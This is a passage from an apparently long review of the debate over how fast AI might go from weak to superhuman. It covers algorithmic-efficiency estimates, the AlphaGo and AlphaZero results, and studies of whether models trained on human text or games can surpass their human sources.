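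Investment has since risen enormously. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, treats this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, because that view predicted the investment and the sudden view made no prediction about it. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the sudden view a one in three chance. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Byrnes rejected this kind of reasoning. He said that the conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and that this doesn't count against it. Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does involve a prediction, because takeoff was slow if other AI transforms the world before AGI arrives.

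*Foom & Doom 1* concedes that very profitable breakthroughs are rarely found many years after they become possible. Byrnes offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose shape required no new technology. He adds the study of cause and effect in statistics, which was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework. Pearl's case is a closer comparison to an undiscovered learning algorithm than suitcases or bats, which few people were trying hard to improve.

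Byrnes's most prominent analogy is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. When he wrote, nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. He took this to show that people can fail for a very long time to find something that exists. The proof didn't have to be complicated, he argued, because many proofs look simple afterwards. He imagined a critic objecting that companies would surely have solved the problem if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, and replied that they might have, but not necessarily.

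An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann stated it. This supports Byrnes's main point, because a proof existed all that time and mathematicians had not found it. If AI made the difference, the result also supports the imagined critic, since companies had by then spent many billions on AI. A rich developer with powerful AI might then also be more likely to find a simple core of intelligence than a small group with toy models. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines. How far the proof counts against that depends on how much of the reasoning the AI did.

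The analogy between a learning algorithm and a proof doesn't help much in estimating takeoff speed because, unlike an incomplete proof, which proves nothing, a learning algorithm that is nine-tenths complete might still learn a good deal.

### Adding human data to a new design

In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt predicts that a weak version of the new algorithm will first run on a huge cluster. He doesn't think a simple core implies a short development time. He says a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing one still took many years of research. The brain also looks to him far more complicated than a language model.

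His other main objection is that the new design could also use imitation. Even if brains make little use of it, an artificial version could train on the best human data with about 10²⁶ FLOP. It would then pass through a long stage of partial ability, so people would see superhuman ability coming.

Byrnes distinguishes imitating someone from predicting them. Being able to predict what Bob would say is useful, but a person with a reflex to repeat whatever Bob says in the same situation would probably learn less well, and Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like AI. Greenblatt thinks it doesn't matter whether learning from human data is called imitation or prediction, so long as the data improves the early versions of the AI. He notes that training language models on miscellaneous code makes them better in quite different contexts, so they learn more from it than how to repeat it.

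Byrnes again replies that he only claims little research separates ASI from the first AI that does something impressive language models can't, so a mixture no better than a language model doesn't contradict him. Greenblatt's objection therefore succeeds only if some mixture is clearly better than language models and clearly short of ASI. That seems quite likely, since developers already combine imitation with reward, and a new learning algorithm could improve one weak area, such as learning on the job, without fixing all the others.

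Greenblatt also names a specific bottleneck, though Byrnes had said he couldn't see one. The first version to match top human experts might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Greenblatt gives only about a 3 percent chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive AI to ASI in under two weeks, before some larger group has built powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's two-year forecast, so 3 percent isn't his estimate for the forecast as a whole. He gives about a 10 percent chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

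### Where past efficiency gains came from

The history of language models offers some evidence on whether a big idea needs a lot of follow-up research, a question Byrnes took up in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). One view is that researchers who try something new in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that they face thousands of person-years of small improvements that together multiply efficiency many times. A short takeoff fits the first view much better.

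Byrnes associates the first view with Christiano, but in 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in about three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice the top of Byrnes's range. Both seem to think that catching up with the available hardware takes little research effort, but they disagree about whether a much better kind of algorithm remains to be found.

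The usual evidence for a long tail is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient at using training compute between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which ideas were responsible, measuring each by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only a tenth of C to reach the same level, the gain at C is 10.

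Researchers first took a small modern Transformer and swapped individual components for older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the whole package measured only 7.9 times better than an LSTM. Improvements that look independent partly do the same job, so multiplying their separate gains exaggerates the total.

The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly poor level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, and that of the Transformer in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, where b is larger than a. Setting the two errors equal gives:

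compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

The exponent is positive, so the gain keeps growing as developers spend more compute, even if nobody has another idea.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2023 levels of compute and attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the two changes together for 88 percent.

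So a few large ideas produced most of the progress, at least in this reconstruction. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the slopes of the curves. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs. The estimate leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained, and the experiments didn't test better data or reinforcement learning.

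Byrnes concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the savings came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). The individual numbers are guesses, but the largest is for data, which is the sort of content Hanson had in mind.

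Several readers thought Byrnes had set the total too low. One pointed to dozens of newer techniques in Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the experiments hadn't covered, including a training method called Muon that may contribute a factor of 2 by itself. The same reader noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two later model families on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, for no obvious reason. Byrnes thinks better data could explain this, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times more text from books.

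MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at a very different rate. It looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025, and includes the training that follows text prediction. Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The rates can be compared by asking how long each would take to close Greenblatt's thousandfold gap:

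| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithm since 2018 | about 1.3× | 26 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 2.1× | 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 2.8× | 7 years |
| MIRI, catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

Only the MIRI rate would close the gap in about two years, and it partly reflects developers catching up with abilities that others had already reached. But Byrnes wouldn't count the slow rates against his view. He takes them as a sign that little remained to be found after the Transformer, and expects that a brain-like algorithm would likewise have no thousandfold gap to close.

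The Transformer is still an imperfect precedent for a sudden takeoff. Its full advantage over the LSTM appeared only over years, as developers built larger clusters, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an idea can look modest in small experiments. If the new algorithm behaved similarly, a group with a few chips might not recognise what it had, but a large developer might, and by then would have the chips to exploit it quickly.

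Byrnes thinks the algorithm he envisions would be more likely than language models to go quickly from weak to superhuman, because it wouldn't depend on collecting better training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test a new version in days or weeks. He infers both differences from his view of how the brain works. The history of language models can't confirm them, because those models have needed a great deal of data and compute at every stage.

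## What Go and chess programs showed about copying humans and learning from scratch

Board games are the one field where developers have tried both copying humans and learning from scratch on the same task and measured the results on the same scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by copying human players, while its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only from games against themselves.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess programmers dealt with this problem by writing rules for judging positions, and Deep Blue used such rules to beat the world champion in 1997. Nobody found rules that worked well enough for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games,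 explains that programs had to learn to judge positions from records of games or from self-play.

### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play and search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the human's move in each of 29.4 million positions. The positions came from 160,000 games on an online server, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur ranks there. After three weeks of training on 50 GPUs, the network correctly predicted 57 percent of moves in games outside its training data, compared with a previous best of 44.4 percent.

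The team rated programs on the Elo scale, which converts a rating difference d into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no looking ahead, the imitation network rated 1,517 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Crazy Stone, a commercial program that held 6 dan on the same server, rated 1,929. One amateur rank is worth roughly 230 points, so the network played nearly two ranks below the weakest players it had copied, who were also 6 dan. One likely reason is that a single bad move can lose a game, even if every other move is one a human would play.

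DeepMind then had the network play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, training it to make winning moves more often. After one day of this training, it beat the pure imitator in more than 80 percent of games. A second network learned to estimate who was winning from 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game.

The last component was Monte Carlo tree search, which explored possible continuations. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and the other, along with quick simulated games, to judge the resulting positions. It then played the move it had explored most. The imitation network gave the search better suggestions than the stronger self-play network did, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

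The complete program had a rating of 2,890 on a single machine, almost 1,400 points above the imitation network alone. A version running on 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Five months later an improved version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### AlphaGo Zero: only the rules

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and repeated this loop:

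1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search explores 1,600 continuations, guided by those outputs, and produces a better set of probabilities.
3. The program chooses a move using the search's probabilities and carries on until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its estimate closer to the actual result.

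Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces is:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of z, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network has a somewhat stronger player to copy, and the search improves as the network does.

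After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. At 72 hours, after 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on four of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. It had rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for new ones. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

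A larger network then trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

| Program | Human games in training | Chips used to play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes, to start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
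| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Master's strength suggests that human data was not a severe handicap, despite the 100–0 result. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some handmade features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, which is 77 percent of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, so most of the improvement came before DeepMind gave up human games. In separate tests, a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

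### Predicting humans and beating them

To compare the two kinds of training directly, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
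| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The self-play network played better than the network trained on human games, though it was worse at predicting human moves. It also made smaller errors in predicting the winner, but this comparison is a little unfair because the other network's training gave that task very little weight.

The self-play network saw no human games, yet it chose the professional's move about half the time. Good players often agree. When they disagree, imitation training rewards the human's move even if it is a mistake, whereas self-play rewards whatever wins. So, at least in Go, a network can be better at predicting human moves and still play worse. Imitators can still surpass the people they copy, as some later chess models trained on human games have done.

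Imitation gave only a temporary advantage here. The program trained from scratch caught up in less than a day because it could generate as many games as it needed.

### AlphaZero and its four hours

AlphaZero used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. Once fully trained, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also beat Elmo in 91.2 percent of games and AlphaGo Zero in 61 percent. In the Stockfish games, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

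In those four hours, it went from making random moves to playing better than any human and better than a program that was already superhuman. But 5,000 TPUs were generating its practice games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate those games, and about 17 years to generate the games from the 30 hours of Go training.

AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the full chess run used 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 240 lifetimes' worth. AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can pass through the human range quickly without copying anyone, but it is no evidence that such a machine would learn as efficiently as a brain,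 which Byrnes's gaming-card estimate requires.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

Yudkowsky responded to AlphaGo Zero within days in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), counting it as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. The program played better without any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and its design was simpler than that of earlier versions. Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far above human level in about two years, without redesigning themselves.

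Hanson replied a day later in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* He pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added another. The important question for AGI is how many such tools a broadly capable system needs, and one strong program built mainly from one tool provides little evidence about that.

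Yudkowsky seems right about Go. The largest gains came from better architecture, which Hanson had expected to matter little, and accumulated human content proved unnecessary. AlphaZero strengthened the point two months later by mastering chess and shogi without a redesign. But Go, chess and shogi are all two-player board games with fixed rules, and each needed its own network and training run, so Hanson's reply about general intelligence still holds.

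### How long is the human range?

Byrnes's comparison of brain-like AGI to AlphaZero depends on the range of human skill being narrow. Greenblatt answers that chess and Go programs took many years to cross that range.

The history supports both of them, depending on where one starts counting. Chess programs entered human tournaments in the 1960s, about thirty years before Deep Blue's victory. In Go, NeuroGo was learning from self-play in 1996 but only reached the level of a weak amateur. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, brought programs up to strong amateur level, but they took almost another decade to beat a professional. Self-play in Go was thus unimpressive for about twenty years, much like the period of obscurity Byrnes expects for his algorithm, and then became superhuman very quickly.

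A rough count of the labour is also close to Byrnes's estimate. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors and appeared 21 months after the AlphaGo paper. If all of them had worked on it full time for those 21 months, that would be about 30 person-years, the top of his range. The count leaves out the chip designers and covers only one game.

Greenblatt also estimated how much compute it takes to cross the range. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of spread. On a bell curve, about 2 percent of players are more than two standard deviations above the average. His starting point is AlphaGo Zero's three-day run:

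- At hour 15 the program rated about 2,400, which he equates with roughly the thousandth-best human. At hour 40 it rated about 4,000, somewhat above the best human.
- The hardware stayed the same, so compute grew by a factor of 40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7, which is 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.
- Among 100,000 players, the thousandth-best is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best about 4.3. The program therefore gained about 1.9.
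- Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives about 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. With a million players the answer is about 3.9.

He lowers this to between 2 and 4, because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. Adjustments to the weights get smaller towards the end of training, which tends to produce a late burst of improvement. The larger 40-day network also apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels.

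Greenblatt puts a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median, the best human at about 4.5 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. The distance to cover is 5.5, so if each tenfold increase in compute adds r standard deviations:

compute multiple = 10^(5.5 ÷ r)

| Gain per tenfold compute (r) | Extra compute needed | Time if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 24 times | 2.0 years |
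| 2 | about 560 times | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | about 38,000 times | 6.6 years |

Greenblatt estimates 30 to 300 times, a slightly narrower range than his inputs give. The bottom row uses the return he expects in practice when AI systems match top humans, and the result is very sensitive to that return.

The last column applies to a developer that has to wait for more chips. One estimate of the brain's computing implies an overhang of 3,100. If a new method arrived with that overhang, its developer would already have enough compute for the first two rows, and the jump could take only as long as a training run. The 38,000-fold increase would require more chips or better algorithms, unless the overhang were as large as Byrnes's guess implies. The returns measured in Go would therefore allow a very fast takeoff if the overhang were large, but the lower returns Greenblatt expects would probably slow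 it down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully determine what each move does. It played about 19 games a second during its three-day run. An AI learning to run a company can't practise on real companies at that speed, and if it practises in a market it simulates itself, it may learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

Self-play also gave the program an opponent that was always at its own level, and Go's exact scoring made the winner of each game clear. Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with automatic tests have fairly similar scoring, which is partly why developers use reinforcement learning to train language models in those areas. Most intellectual work can't be scored this reliably.

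The task was also narrow. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that AI systems that were very skilled at a specific task often failed when that task changed even slightly. AGI would have to handle such changes.

For these reasons, AlphaZero's speed is closer to a best case than a typical one. The shape of its progress may carry over to AGI better than its speed does. Nothing in its training referred to human ability, so it had no particular reason to slow down at human level, and the same would be true of a from-scratch AGI.

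The order of events in Go supports Byrnes's argument less well. He has compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and his new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors, while calling the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. A new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute, which is very different from a small group doing it with a few gaming cards.

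AlphaGo was also a mixture of imitation, self-play and search, and it beat Lee Sedol 19 months before DeepMind published a version that used no human games. That fits Greenblatt's prediction that developers will mix human data into a new design. It fits less well with the long stage of partial ability he expects, since AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee Sedol in only five months.

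## Whether a model trained on human text is held near human level

AlphaGo needed self-play and search to overtake the amateurs it had copied. Language models start with imitation too. In pre-training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and the training program scores it on the token the author really wrote:

error = −log₂(probability given to the actual next token)

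The error is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of 50 percent, and about 6.6 bits if the probability was 1 percent.

The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose 30 percent of people who write "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and the rest with "Canberra". The best-scoring model also gives "Sydney" a probability of 30 percent, and a model that was certain of "Canberra" would score worse. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues against a conclusion that people often draw from this, that pre-training on human text can't take a model past human intelligence. People who draw it reason that if training only matches a model to its data, nothing would lead the model to acquire an ability that played no part in producing the data.

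### A new internet for every step up

Roger Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) bases an argument about takeoff speed on the idea of a ceiling. Dearnaley accepts that a very large model would do some superhuman things. It could learn to write, in a single pass, the kind of encyclopedia articles and scientific papers that groups of people produce slowly over many rounds of editing. It could also portray an average person more accurately than any novelist, but an accurate portrayal would be only as clever as that person.

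Dearnaley measures ability by IQ, though he doubts that very high scores mean much. Only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, so the training text contains little from above that level and nothing from far above it. He thinks developers could probably extrapolate to 180 and perhaps to 200 or 220, with 240 as a generous upper limit. Greater speed, a larger vocabulary and fewer mistakes are easy to extrapolate, but it is much harder to guess how a mind would solve problems that nobody in the data could solve, or what it would achieve after growing up among equally clever teachers and colleagues.

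To get further, he sees only one reasonable approach. The developers have their IQ-240 agents write at least an internet's worth of text, then train a new model on it. An agent k times smarter needs at least k times as many weights, so each piece of text costs k times as much to write. By the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, a model with k times as many weights also needs k times as much text. This gives:

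cost of a generation of text = k (amount) × k (cost per piece) = k²

From IQ 100 to 240, k is 2.4, so producing the new text takes 5.76 times as much compute as simulating the writing of the original internet. Developers got the original text almost for free.

If each generation is twice as smart as the last, its text takes four times as much compute to produce. Suppose available compute doubles each round, which is just enough to run the smarter agents at the old speed. Each generation then takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three take two, four and eight years, and ability has grown 16-fold after 15 years. On this measure ability rises at a constant rate, whereas foom requires it to accelerate.

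The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute quadrupled in each round, every generation would take the same time, and with still faster growth the generations would get shorter. Dearnaley admits that he picked the doubling partly because it gives an interesting result. He expects slow growth eventually because there is a limit to how much computing a given amount of matter can do, and signals can't travel faster than light. That limit looks distant. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase in compute needed to double ability would take 14 months, until construction slowed down.

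The k² law also applies to human-written text. Training a model k times larger on k times as much text takes k² times as much compute, and developers have been scaling up this way for years. Running a model takes about a third of the compute per word that training does, so writing the text would add about a third to the compute needed to train on it, or several times that if the agents work through many drafts and use the chips less efficiently. This is expensive, but a rich developer could afford the first round.

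Dearnaley also assumes that smarter models won't learn more efficiently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that they will need much less data. Dearnaley replies that the agents a model simulates may reason well, but the procedure that adjusts the model's weights doesn't use their reasoning. He grants that people learn from far fewer words, which he attributes to the brain's evolved structure and perhaps to everything people see, hear and touch. If AI researchers, human or artificial, found a procedure that learned as efficiently as a person, his estimate would no longer apply. But the true cost could also be higher than he estimates, because he leaves out the physical experiments an IQ-240 scientist would have to run before writing a paper.

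He doubts that changing the design would remove the problem. A mind k times smarter still needs k times the computing power to run, and to reach its full ability it needs the knowledge and methods that minds of its own level have developed. If that body of knowledge grows as kᶜ, with c between 1 and 2, each generation takes k^(1 + c) times as much computation as the last, which is four to eight times as much for k = 2. This resembles Hanson's view that ability is mostly accumulated content.

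AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in a three-day run without its network getting larger. A game between superhuman players therefore took about as much computation to generate as a game between beginners, and the program developed its own techniques. Go is only a board game, but a from-scratch AGI might likewise get much smarter without getting larger. It would still have to do its own science, and some of that takes time in a laboratory.

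Dearnaley expects the ceiling to matter only some time after AGI, when many cheap agents are already somewhat smarter than the smartest person who ever lived. Even if he is right, scientific and economic progress would be very fast, but those agents might take a long time to produce a much smarter successor.

### Text records more than its authors understood

Yudkowsky (2023) denies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that prediction has a human ceiling, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody can easily multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model that has seen only "8,051 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. With large enough primes, no known method would work in a reasonable time, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it. The example shows only that an author's intelligence doesn't limit how hard their text is to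 predict.

Ordinary text contains more realistic cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists ran because they couldn't predict the outcome. An author may spend days on an essay that the model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds the example of games between copies of Stockfish, which people post online. Predicting the moves well requires superhuman chess ability.

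*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses. The article describes a hypothetical AI that has no text from after 1601 and must predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI helped it work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction, whether or not Brahe could have worked that out himself.

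Finzi and colleagues tested the general principle on small artificial problems. They took random 32-bit strings, applied a simple rule four times, and had a language model predict the output with h of the original bits hidden. Producing the output only requires applying the rule four times, but predicting it requires working out which of the 2ʰ possible combinations of hidden bits fit the output seen so far. The models learned to do this, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were trying every possibility.

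An easier puzzle used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol depended on the one before. The researchers gave the model some of the probabilities and hid the others. The model learned to use the ones it had and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. The program that generated the data never estimated anything, so a predictor can learn a method that its source doesn't contain. Whether it does so depends on how much compute it takes to find the method.

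Some readers of Yudkowsky's post accepted his conclusion but disputed his claim that predicting text is a harder task than being human. A critic replied that this depends on how good the predictions have to be, since predicting text almost perfectly is harder than being human, but predicting it moderately well may not be. A narrower version of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because the training score keeps rewarding improvement above human level, but a real model won't necessarily improve that far.

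Training also tends to give little reward for scientific discoveries, because it averages the error over all the text, and planetary tables and lists of prime factors make up a tiny fraction of that text. A model can usually lower its error more by learning another fact or an author's style than by making a discovery, though a discovery that improved predictions in many places at once would lower it more. The If Anyone Builds It page also notes that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, which suggests that a model can learn to predict the planets' motion without finding Newton's law.

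Researchers have recently begun to run something like the Brahe test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were according to the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several historical models, most of which had 1.3 to 1.4 times as much error on text from after their cutoff dates. A modern Llama model with a 2023 cutoff did no better, at 1.42 times. These results are only weak evidence of a ceiling, because even an extremely intelligent reader in 1930 couldn't have predicted most later news.

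Programming is a fairer test, since a clever reader can learn a lot from a few examples. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models some short Python programs, then asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only trivial problems, either by writing one-line programs or by making small changes to an example. The best solution took a function that shifted every letter forward by five and changed a plus sign to a minus, so that it shifted them back. Results improved slowly as the models grew.

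None of this comes close to discovering general relativity from text written before 1911, a test that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. But talkie is small. Its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP (by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token), a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. Errors in scanning old books also made its training text much less useful. Some later text had slipped into the training data too, since the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. That would make the model look better at prediction than it was.

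### What a model can do and what it does

Even if a model learned more than any author knew, its ordinary output might not show it. To continue a text as its author would, a model has to include the author's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress playing a character. She has to guess which errors the character would make, but guessing correctly doesn't make her equally prone to error.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of Maia-2, a chess model that predicts what a human with a given rating would play. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the model, using the same weights, makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity.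 The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed between the novice and expert settings, so the model still represented the threats when it played like a novice.

The researchers next retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move and holds 8.2 percent of the weights. At ratings below 1200, the model found the best move 14.4 percent of the time before this retraining and 82.8 percent of the time after it.

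For takeoff, this means a developer may be able to bring out hidden ability cheaply, without collecting another internet's worth of data. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions where Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest setting, so the experiment recovered ability that the model already showed at that setting. It doesn't show that imitators have hidden abilities beyond those of the best people they copy. The researchers also trained a separate last layer for each chess concept, and these layers worked much less well on positions that involved other concepts.

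### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Imitators can surpass the people they copy even without hidden insight, because people make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the rules or shown a board.

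A setting called temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. If it gives move i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability:

pᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of pⱼ^(1/τ) over all moves j

Suppose 40 percent of players would find the good move in some position, and the rest would split evenly among three bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40 percent of the time, as the players do. That rises to 57 percent at a temperature of 0.5, and near zero the model always plays the good move. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the people in the data. It would also make the model from the Australian example answer "Canberra" every time.

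At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent in the weakest model. Most of the benefit came from a few positions in which the model avoided a blunder. The researchers also proved that a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert in a simplified setting where every expert contributes equally to every kind of position.

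The third model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because players rated up to 1500 vary less in their choices, and the data did show less variety. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which corrects mistakes only when different players make different ones. If most players make the same mistake, the model makes it every time. AlphaGo's imitation network, which stayed weaker than the strong amateurs it copied, fits this pattern. The gain may therefore be smallest near the top of the human range, where it would matter most for a takeoff.

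In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging of errors from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts and had simulated experts write about it. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and were wrong about the rest, a model trained on all their writing got more than 80 percent right. On each question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

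A model can also surpass the people it imitates by learning whom to copy on which subject. Some simulated experts knew as little as 1 percent of the facts, but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. This is why a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law competently, though few people can.

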